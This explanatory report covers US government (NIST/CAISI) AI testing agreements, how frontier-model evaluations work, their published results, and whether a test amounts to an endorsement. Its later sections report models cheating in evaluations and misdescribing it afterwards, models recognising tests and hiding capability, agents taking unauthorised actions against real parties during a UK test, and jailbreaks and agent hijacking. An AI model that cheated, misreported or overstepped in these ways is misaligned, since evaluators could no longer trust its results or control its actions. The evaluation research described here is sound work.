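The current text therefore contains more than the 2023 template. NIST gives the current version to qualifying applicants and does not appear to have published it.

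### The ARIA agreement

NIST has used a quite different agreement for ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), a research programme in which testers and ordinary users try out chatbots that do everyday tasks, such as planning meals or discussing a television series without giving away the plot. That agreement, the *Data Transfer Agreement for Proprietary Software, Proprietary Data, and Non-Proprietary Data*, rests on NIST's general powers and its statutory role in AI standards rather than on the CRADA statute.

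Each system stays on its provider's servers. NIST receives login credentials and the software needed to connect, and its contractors run a website where people talk to the chatbot. Trained assessors then judge the conversations. NIST may not alter the provider's systems or access them in any other way, and it must delete the connecting software and credentials within 60 days after the project ends. It may keep one secure copy to show that it followed the rules.

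ARIA's terms on results would alarm a developer with an unreleased model. The agreement classes the chatbot's answers as non-proprietary. NIST may publish the anonymised conversations, the assessors' scores and its own analysis, and may share the conversations and scores with other companies that have entered systems in the programme. The provider may publish its own chatbot's answers after the project ends, but not the rest of the logs. Unlike a consortium member under clause 4.5, it has no right to review NIST's findings before publication.

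The ARIA text also has no clause on FOIA requests. If the journalist requested the conversations, the provider would struggle to claim they were confidential, because it agreed that NIST may publish them. FOIA's exemption for confidential commercial information would probably protect the credentials and connecting software, but NIST could not simply rely on the CRADA statute's ban on disclosure, because the agreement is not presented as a CRADA.

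Unlike the consortium template, the ARIA agreement contains no indemnity from the provider. It leaves NIST's liability to existing federal law. The provider does not guarantee that its software works or that NIST's use of it will not infringe a patent. The agreement also preserves the legal rights of employees who report wrongdoing to Congress or an inspector general.

The agreement expires on 1 February 2027. Either side may end it sooner on 30 days' notice. NIST must then stop using the chatbot within those 30 days, but it may keep using the answers it has already collected. A provider that disliked its early results could therefore withdraw from further testing but could not suppress those results.

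### The OpenMined agreement

On 27 March 2026 CAISI announced a CRADA with OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes software for working with data that its owner does not want to share. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes the purpose and scope of the work but does not include the agreement. The partners will study how to evaluate AI systems when the model, data or test questions must remain confidential. They will use OpenMined's PySyft, a program that lets an outsider run an approved calculation on data held by someone else and receive only the result.

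In frontier testing, developers want to protect their model weights and the government wants to protect its classified test questions. Software that kept both secret would make the confidentiality clauses less important, because each side would rely less on the other's promise. CAISI and OpenMined have agreed to research such methods, but their announcement does not mention any developer's model.

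Because the agreement is a CRADA, some of its terms follow from the statute. For example, NIST may not pay OpenMined under it or disclose OpenMined's confidential information. The confidentiality protection extends only to parties to a CRADA, so OpenMined's agreement would not protect a developer that let CAISI test a model with OpenMined's software. The developer's protection would have to come from its own agreement with CAISI or from the general law.

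### Could the testing agreements be CRADAs?

The testing agreements might be cooperative research and development agreements, whatever their titles. The statute covers "any agreement" that fits its definition, and the testing agreements come close. A federal laboratory contributes its evaluators' time and a company contributes access to a model, both for research within the laboratory's mission. It is unclear whether the agreements commit these resources to specified research, as the definition requires. A memorandum that only sets up a framework for later cooperation might not.

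NIST's usage counts against the idea that these agreements are CRADAs. It put "CRADA" in the headline when CAISI signed an agreement with OpenMined, but has not used the term for any of the agreements with frontier developers. NIST also does not need a CRADA to test a model, since section 3710a leaves an agency's other powers intact.

If the agreements are CRADAs, federal law forbids NIST to disclose the developers' confidential information or to pay for access under the agreements, and requires the Commerce Department to keep a record of each one. If they are ordinary memoranda, the developers depend on any confidentiality terms they negotiated, on FOIA's exemptions, and on the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose business secrets without legal authority.

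Even if the testing agreements were known to be CRADAs, their terms would still be unknown. NIST's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* (2018), its standard form for a single partner, has room for exceptions and changes, and a leading AI company has the lawyers and bargaining power to obtain them. NIST said in May 2026 that the new testing agreements had the flexibility to respond quickly to advances in AI, which suggests that they leave many details for the parties to settle as they go. The agreements might also allow withdrawal on 30 days' notice, but this is a guess based on NIST's two published AI texts, which both do.

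A FOIA request might settle the matter, but the government might withhold the agreements. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes a lawsuit over the White House framework for early access to models, which is separate from CAISI's testing agreements. In October the government withheld all 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that 28 of them were messages to AI companies about which partners could have early access to a model. The government argued, among other things, that it had drawn the partners' names from the companies' confidential customer lists. It could make a similar argument about a testing agreement that described a developer's security arrangements or release plans.

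Journalists have had more success obtaining records of military contracts. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on records about OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that *The Intercept* sued to obtain. All four companies also have testing agreements with CAISI. Procurement contracts differ from both CRADAs and memoranda, and the CRADA statute's ban on disclosure does not cover them. Still, the case shows that the government can sometimes release records of its dealings with these companies, even on military matters.

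## What happens when the government tests a model?

The testing agreements are unpublished, but CAISI has released enough results to show how an evaluation works. Its fullest accounts of pre-release testing are from late 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) and examined two American models with its British counterpart. Its reports from 2025 and 2026 are about Chinese models.

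### From access to feedback

An evaluation starts with access to the model. If the model is unreleased, the developer lets the evaluators use it for a while before launch. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024) describes the length of this access only as a "limited period."

For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by contrast, evaluators downloaded the published weights from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and ran them on the centre's cloud servers. They did not use Z.ai's online service, so Z.ai could not see the questions. They accessed the OpenAI and Anthropic models in the same assessment over the internet, which suggests that CAISI can do this kind of testing without holding American developers' weights.

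Next the evaluators choose which dangers to look for. In 2024 they covered biology, hacking, and the ability to write software and improve other AI models. They also published results on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards, but not on OpenAI's o1's. Other agencies lend expertise. According to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* (2024), the NSA and CISA helped the American team with the hacking tests, and the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology.

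The evaluators then pick tasks and choose other models to attempt them for comparison. A score of 45% on a set of hacking challenges means little alone. If models already on the market score 44%, the new one probably adds little to what attackers can do. If they score 10%, the new model may add much more, and the developer and the government have reason to discuss that risk.

In the 2024 tests, models answered questions and carried out tasks as agents. Another model usually graded the answers, and a human expert checked the grades. In the agent tasks, the model worked in a simulated computer environment with software tools until it succeeded or ran out of steps. Scientists also watched the models work and probed their strengths and weaknesses. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, specialists also tried to get past the safeguards.

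An agent task needs a scaffold, which is software that passes the model's commands to its tools and returns the results. It also needs a limit on how much text the model can read and write. CAISI now uses a standard scaffold and, for its main hacking and programming tests, allows about a million "weighted tokens" per task. A token is a fragment of text, and tokens the model writes count more than tokens it reads.

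Both institutes gave the developer their findings before release. Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, and the public summary followed four weeks later. The gap for o1 was 13 days. Neither summary records whether the developer changed anything as a result.

Later work provides evidence of changes. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says that the two institutes help OpenAI and Anthropic find and fix weaknesses. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI credited its work with NIST for insights into two new vulnerabilities in its systems. OpenAI's engineers had at first thought that nobody could exploit them. Help with finding and fixing weaknesses is probably the clearest benefit a developer gets from the arrangement, and it doesn't depend on a public report.

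### Why testers ask for weaker safeguards

To measure capability separately from refusals, testers need a model that will answer. Developers can supply one by removing two layers of safeguards. System-level safeguards are filters around the model, such as a second program that blocks requests about hacking. Model-level safeguards are the refusals the model learned in training.

In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI tested the American comparison models' capabilities with their filters off but their trained refusals in place. For the safeguard tests, it used American models with the same filters that the public gets. Some unpublished tests may use models with fewer safeguards than these, since developers supply CAISI with some models that have had safeguards removed.

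Removing safeguards makes a test more informative but more dangerous. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cyber evaluation in July 2026 in which the institute had switched off the developers' filters and given the models access to the open internet. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. The institute found no resulting harm. It had judged the risk of internet access acceptable with earlier, weaker models and had not reconsidered quickly enough. It has since begun to tighten network access and monitor such tests as they run. NIST has issued practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation.

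### The 2024 tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

Each institute ran its own tasks on the two American models, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The institutes compared the upgraded Sonnet with its predecessor and with OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. They compared o1 with the same three models and the upgraded Sonnet.

| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
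|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: hacking tasks at "apprentice" level | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving a machine-learning model | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

On the machine-learning test, 0% meant no improvement and 100% meant the largest improvement humans had achieved. The other figures are percentages of tasks solved.

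Sonnet did well at programming and otherwise performed about as well as its rivals. The institutes judged o1 to be roughly level with the other models except in cryptography, where it solved three challenges that none of the others could.

In biology, only the American institute published findings. Sonnet matched the comparison models on multiple-choice research questions but in most cases fell well short of human experts. It improved when evaluators gave it bioinformatics software, and sometimes beat the experts. o1 also improved with such tools.

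Using publicly known techniques, US AISI got past Sonnet's built-in safeguards in most cases, and UK AISI did so routinely. This was the least comfortable result of the tests, but it was not a finding that Sonnet was unsafe to release. Both institutes noted that other models had similar weaknesses and that a developer may have further protections outside the model. Anthropic had already released Sonnet by the time the result became public.

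The institutes called both sets of findings preliminary. That autumn they also tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with Singapore's institute, but NIST said the purpose was to learn how to run joint tests, not to produce new results. Two of the three benchmarks used in that exercise were probably too easy to distinguish between good models.

### DeepSeek and Kimi in 2025

CAISI's next published evaluation had a different purpose. Under America's AI Action Plan, the centre had to study Chinese frontier models and publish the results. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

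The security gap was larger. When evaluators used a common technique for getting past safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on, an attack known as agent hijacking. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

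Secretary Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. That is a political reading of a technical comparison, and an agency whose secretary talks this way has a motive to find fault with Chinese models. CAISI's later reports suggest that it has not simply looked for faults, because they include several results that favour the Chinese models, on cost and on resistance to hijacking.

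In November 2025 the centre tested Kimi K2 Thinking, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI (2025) found it the most capable Chinese model at its release, though only modestly better than DeepSeek's V3.1. Kimi's answers matched about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. The 2026 assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 include no test for party talking points.

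### DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It compared the model with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini and Anthropic's Opus 4.6. CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was the best Chinese model it had tested and was about eight months behind the American frontier, roughly level with GPT-5.

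That estimate depends on a statistical method that psychologists developed for exams, called item response theory. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

so a model has an even chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten.

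V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. A gap of 460 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 14. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, the method predicts that GPT-5.5 will solve it about 93% of the time.

The method measures all skills on a single scale, so a model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking gets a middling score that describes neither ability. CAISI gave its five subject areas equal weight, which is reasonable, but a different weighting would probably give a different lag.

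DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro about level with American models only two months old. Both comparisons can be accurate, because the developer and the government chose different tests. V4 Pro nearly matched its rivals on well-known public benchmarks but did much worse on newer or unpublished ones. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. A developer can tune a model to public questions, even unintentionally, but not to questions it has never seen. CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not pick the ones that made V4 Pro look bad.

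V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model in ability and cost, on five of the seven benchmarks that CAISI could compare.

### GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI (2026) completed its assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July. The scores below are percentages from that assessment.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
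|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (turning known flaws into attacks) | 21.4 | Not tested | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 39.3 | 32 (estimated) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
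| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school competition mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

The last two rows hardly distinguish the models. All five can do the mathematics, so that benchmark no longer shows which model is ahead. The models differ on long practical tasks such as hacking and programming, which also matter most for national security.

CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months old, and its hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was four months old. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI disagreed because GLM-5.2 scored well below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

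The safeguard results were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve similar work without a stated criminal purpose. It answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models. None of the 31 public hijacking attacks worked on it. Attacks that CAISI's software adapted to the model sometimes succeeded, but GLM-5.2 withstood more of them than the other open-weight models did.

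The biology test measured whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, not whether the answers were correct. CAISI's 2026 reports on V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 therefore give no public measure of how much either model could help someone make a biological weapon. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its refusals, so the safeguard scores show only how easily a person could misuse the model while its refusals are intact.

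### Kimi K3, the latest joint exercise

The most recent joint American and British results concern Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July and covered only hacking.

On ExploitBench, which uses 41 real flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser, K3 scored 32%. It never managed to run code of its choice on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

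The institutes also tested K3 on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most capable American models had completed it in six and seven out of ten.

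The institutes concluded from that one success that K3 can attack a small, poorly defended network by itself if someone tells it to and gives it a way in. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately included a route to the goal. A well-run company would be a harder target. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any part of the attack.

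### How much is public?

In May 2026 NIST reported more than 40 completed evaluations. By then CAISI had published results for about eight models, not counting those it used only for comparison: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, Llama 3.1 405B, three DeepSeek models from 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Even if each model counts as a separate evaluation, more than 30 evaluations remain unpublished. The unpublished number is probably higher, because NIST gave its total while describing the agreements with American developers and may not have counted the Chinese models.

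The detailed recent reports concern Chinese open-weight models, though Moonshot had not yet published K3's weights when the institutes reported on it. NIST also lists an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026. The most recent pre-deployment evaluation of an American model on the same list is of o1, from December 2024.

American models appear in the newer reports as comparisons, which is how the public learned CAISI's hacking scores for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. But a comparison score does not show what CAISI found when it examined the model before release, how well the model's safeguards held, or what the developer fixed.

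### Time and effort

A limited test can miss a capability. In 2024 US AISI and UK AISI acknowledged that more time and resources could have widened their findings. The version of o1 they tested had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. They adjusted their agents to compensate, but warned that a version better suited to tool use might do better on many tests. Moonshot's hosting arrangements also limited the testing of K3, so the institutes estimated the model's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone.

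Evaluators call the work of drawing out what a model can do "elicitation", and small choices in it can change the scores. CAISI found that scores were 5 to 10% lower without the prompt that Z.ai supplied for mathematics questions. CAISI also gets lower scores than other evaluators on SWE-Bench Verified, probably because of its prompts, scaffold and budget. The gains from biology software in 2024 are further evidence that such choices matter.

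Using the same scaffold and budget for every model makes a comparison fairer, but it does not show the most any of them could do. An attacker with a month can build better tools than an evaluator with a few days. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a paper from the British institute, notes that a pass rate alone does not reveal whether more engineering would let the model solve more tasks. Passing a test is therefore strong evidence that a model has a capability, while failing is much weaker evidence that it does not.

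### Models that cheat

Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is, while cheating usually makes it look stronger. In 2025 Maia Hamin and Benjamin Edelman of NIST defined cheating as solving a task by exploiting a gap between what the test should measure and how the evaluators built it. The definition does not require intent to deceive.

Researchers searched CAISI's old test records with a tool that uses several AI models as reviewers. Each reviewer reads the record of a run and rates its confidence that the model cheated. People then checked the reported cases of successful cheating. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, models succeeded by cheating in 0.3% of the records, mostly by finding the answer online. The figure was 4.8% on CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, where the task was to exploit a particular software flaw. Some models instead overwhelmed the server until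 it stopped responding, and the automatic grader counted this as a success.

These are minimum figures, since the tool can miss cases. CAISI found that failed attempts were much more common. Every model it checked on Cybench tried to guess an answer at least once.

Newer models still have this problem. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked attempted to cheat in its hacking tests. GPT-5.4's rate was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. When asked afterwards, the models often failed to mention what they had done or described it as allowed. Their written reasoning did not reliably reveal the cheating either.

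UK AISI reads the records by hand before publishing and believes no undetected cheating has inflated its results. Reading them by hand takes time, which is scarce before a launch. CAISI recommends closing loopholes in the tasks, stating the rules clearly in the instructions, and using AI tools to help review the records.

### Models that recognise a test

A model might also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. The second International AI Safety Report, which an international group of experts published in February 2026, found that some models can do this, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Systems Now Hide Dangerous Capabilities During Testing* (2026). Evaluators will underestimate a model's capability if it performs below its ability, and overestimate its safeguards if it behaves more safely than it would outside the test.

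It is hard to tell how much this affects CAISI's results. Many of its tests look artificial, and a model asked to find a hidden string of characters on a practice server may well infer that it is being tested. UK AISI had full records of the July 2026 incident and still could not be certain when its agent had recognized that it was acting in the real world.

### What a score means

Small differences between scores may be chance. On the 40 American hacking challenges in 2024, o1 solved 18 (45%), the best comparison model solved 14 (35%), and Sonnet solved 13 (32.5%), one fewer than the comparison model.

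*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026) recommends that evaluators state the statistical model behind their analysis. It separates "benchmark accuracy", performance on a fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", performance on the wider population of similar questions (ExecutiveGov). A government mostly cares about generalized accuracy, because attackers will not confine themselves to the 40 challenges in the test.

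The uncertainty is larger for that purpose, because the chosen challenges might be unusually easy or hard. If the 40 challenges were a random sample, the standard error of o1's score would be the square root of 0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 40, or about 8 percentage points, so its success rate on similar challenges could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 60%. The comparison with other models is somewhat more reliable than this range suggests, because o1 solved every challenge that any of them solved.

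AI 800-3 favours generalized linear mixed models, a family of methods that estimate both each question's difficulty and the AI model's ability. CAISI's exam method is closely related. Such methods can measure uncertainty more precisely and show which questions most affect a result, if evaluators specify them correctly.

Comparing scores across reports is risky because the test itself can change. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 57% on the machine-learning tasks in the first joint report of 2024. A month later, as one of the comparison models for o1, it scored at most 49%, the best result among those models. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's assessment and 24% in the joint report on K3. The institutes did not explain either difference, but changes to the scaffold or settings are a likely cause.

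According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), NIST's draft guidance on benchmarks, AI 800-2, covers three stages of testing: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The guidance covers only automated benchmarks, not tests that involve people.

Uplift is how much a model helps people do a task, and uplift studies come closest to measuring it. Researchers give one group the model and another only ordinary resources, such as a search engine, then compare how they do on the same task. A benchmark score cannot measure uplift, because a model that knows a great deal about biology may add little for a trained biologist, while one that knows less may be a real help to a beginner. Uplift studies are slow and expensive, and for the worst dangers researchers have to use a harmless substitute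 task. NIST's guidance on measuring uplift, SP 2400-801, is still a draft.

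## Does a government test amount to an endorsement?

Legally, a CAISI evaluation is a measurement. No known US rule treats a good score as permission to release a model or as a recommendation to use it. Officials and companies have nonetheless talked about tests as if they were approvals. In June 2026, Anthropic had to withdraw a model three days after launch, even though government testers had examined its safeguards.

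### Evaluation, certification and endorsement

Governments judge products in several ways, and each supports a different claim by the seller.

| Term | What the government does | Example outside AI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Measures a product and reports the result | The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration gives cars one to five stars for crash protection. A one-star car is legal to sell if it meets separate safety standards |
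| Certification | Finds formally that a product meets a stated requirement | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate for an airliner's design before airlines may fly it |
| Accreditation | Finds that a laboratory is competent to test | NIST accredits laboratories that test building materials for asbestos |
| Procurement approval | Decides that a product suits the government's own use | The US military keeps lists of products that have passed its tests, for its buyers to choose from |
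| Endorsement | Recommends a product or company to others | In March 2025 Commerce Secretary Lutnick told Fox News viewers to buy Tesla shares |

The military's lists carry a notice that a listing is not an endorsement. NIST likewise forbids a laboratory's clients from presenting an accredited test report as NIST's approval of their product.

Federal ethics rules also bar officials from using public office to endorse a product or company, unless a statute gives them the job of promoting it or they are documenting that it meets an agency's standards. A watchdog group complained that Lutnick's advice on Tesla broke this rule. CAISI has not published a standard that a frontier model could pass or fail, so it cannot document that a model meets one.

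### What NIST lets companies claim

The clearest statement of the formal position is in the template agreement for NIST's AI consortium, where clauses 7.4 and 7.5 bar a company from implying that NIST endorses it or its products. NIST uses a similar agreement at its cybersecurity centre, under which it neither evaluates nor endorses commercial products. The unpublished testing agreements probably contain similar terms, but this is a guess based on NIST's usual practice.

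Lutnick has described the centre's job differently. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes a speech he gave on 27 May 2025, shortly before he renamed the centre. He said people want "a place to go" where they can find out whether someone has checked a model and ask, "Is this a safe model?" In the same speech he promised not to regulate.

CAISI can tell a customer whether it has checked a model. To say that the model is safe, it would have to decide how much risk is acceptable for a given use. CAISI's published reports compare models and describe their weaknesses, but they don't make that decision. If CAISI answered yes to Lutnick's question, most people would take that as an endorsement, whatever the contract called it.

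### How developers use the tests

Companies began citing government testing before it had produced any results. When Anthropic signed its memorandum in 2024, its co-founder Jack Clark said the institute's expertise would help "rigorously test our models", according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). Developers also mention government tests in system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. These mentions can be accurate and still mislead, because a reader who learns that the government tested a model for biological risks, and that the company then released it, will probably infer that the model passed.

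Anthropic later reported government researchers' opinion of its safeguards as well as the test itself. On 9 June 2026 it had released Claude Fable 5 for general use, along with Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model but has fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both, which it lifted on 30 June. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said CAISI researchers had tested Fable's old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong".

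Those are Anthropic's words, and CAISI has published no report on Fable that customers could use to check them. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75* says officials had reportedly told CAISI earlier in June to stop making its evaluations public. CAISI published results on Chinese models in July, so any such instruction either excluded those models or didn't last.

If Anthropic's testing agreement has a no-endorsement clause like those in the consortium template, the company's claim about CAISI comes close to a breach. Such a clause doesn't restrict what the commerce secretary can say, and Lutnick himself wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports. His statement left the government in no position to complain about Anthropic's claim.

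Lutnick was also partly approving a set of promises. According to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (2026), Anthropic promised to look for and fix security weaknesses, contribute to standards for later models, and tell the government about malicious use. A certificate, by contrast, would be based on the model's properties. By September Lutnick was vouching for the company as a whole. "We trust Anthropic," he said in an interview reported in Axios' *Lutnick* (2026), adding that it had done what the administration asked.

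### Federal purchasing

GSA, the government's central purchasing agency, launched its USAi platform as an "evaluation suite" that is free for other agencies. More than 25 agencies were using it by June 2026, and GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year (Bordoloi, 2026, *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies*).

On 18 March, NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) announced a memorandum between CAISI and GSA on how to test models on this platform. CAISI is to help agencies measure performance, security and functionality in the work their staff actually do, before and after they adopt a model. According to GSA, CAISI supplies tools and advice on method, and GSA evaluates the models. The two will also write guidelines and checklists for other agencies.

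CAISI does not clear products for purchase. Its checklists could still work like a pass mark if dozens of agencies adopted them, because a developer whose model failed would lose a large customer. Meeting them would show only that a model suits government offices, not that it is safe. A model that drafts good benefit letters might also be alarmingly good at finding flaws in a power company's software, and a purchasing test need not check for that.

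### Export packages

The American AI Exports Program comes closer to endorsement. Under Executive Order 14320, the Commerce Department selects "full-stack" packages of American AI for sale abroad, which combine several layers such as chips, models and applications (International Trade Administration, 2025). Groups of companies could submit proposals from 1 April to 30 June 2026.

The commerce secretary evaluates the proposals after consulting the secretaries of State, War and Energy and the director of the White House science office, according to the law firm Steptoe. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) says selection may bring priority in government advocacy and export licence review, as well as referrals for federal financing.

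When American diplomats urge a foreign ministry to buy a package, they endorse it in the ordinary sense. The ethics rules probably allow this, since promoting exports is part of the department's statutory work. But the officials are recommending a commercial offer, and no published description of the programme makes a CAISI test a condition of selection. A foreign buyer could easily miss this, because the International Trade Administration advertises the programme as delivering "secure, scalable AI systems". Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn against letting the programme become a way to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. If that happened, a buyer could infer little from selection, even about a package's commercial merits.

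### Did officials give assurances about Fable?

In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londoño (2026) says Anthropic claimed officials had assured it that Fable was safe. He links to the company's statement of 12 June, but it contains no such claim.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company worked with the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own teams to attack Fable's safeguards for "thousands of hours in total". It does not say how many of those hours were the government's. Anthropic said the tests showed that the safeguards were much more effective than those of any earlier model, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. These are Anthropic's conclusions, and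 it did not attribute them to an official.

The closest thing to an assurance came from an anonymous source close to the company, who said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned release date and that the government did not object. Some laws treat silence as consent. For example, a drug company may start a clinical trial 30 days after applying to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) unless the agency objects. No such law applied to Fable, and even the FDA can halt a trial after it has begun.

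Officials said they had set conditions before the launch. A senior official told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) that, given those expectations, Anthropic had not taken the request to fix problems seriously enough. Other sources told the outlet that the government had made clear Fable would be the first test case for the June executive order. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science advisory council, said a trusted partner had found a way past the safeguards and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything and that it received no details in the first call, only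 90 minutes to take the model down.

Neither account mentions an official telling Anthropic that Fable was safe to release. The government had tested the safeguards and knew the release date, which Anthropic could reasonably have taken as a good sign, but this did not amount to a promise.

### What a favourable result commits a government to

Even a written assurance might not have helped. US courts seldom hold the government to an official's mistaken advice. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a former Navy welder lost six months of disability benefits because a Navy office had given him wrong advice about how much he could earn. The Supreme Court refused to make the government pay.

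One agency's finding does not bind the others. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that in late June 2026 some agencies had judged Fable safe to return, but the Pentagon and the NSA had not yet agreed. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau, told a House committee that the controls on Fable had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. The Commerce Department could therefore restrict a model without first consulting the other agencies whose experts might have tested it.

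A good result gives the developer evidence to cite in defense of its model. Before launch, testers had failed to find a universal jailbreak. After launch, Amazon's researchers found a way to make Fable identify some software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow, so the earlier result still held. It added that at least eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Administration officials, however, told Fox Business that the bypass gave access to Mythos's full hacking abilities.

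The public evidence favours Anthropic on this point. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. Londoño notes that officials gave only verbal evidence and cited no expert evaluation. Even so, the earlier tests did not prevent the withdrawal.

### Arguments for a public pass mark

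A public pass mark would be a published set of conditions that a model must meet to count as acceptable. Hospitals and banks that want to use a frontier model cannot test it for biological or hacking risks themselves, so they must now rely largely on what the developer chooses to report. A pass mark would answer Lutnick's question for them, provided they knew what the mark covered.

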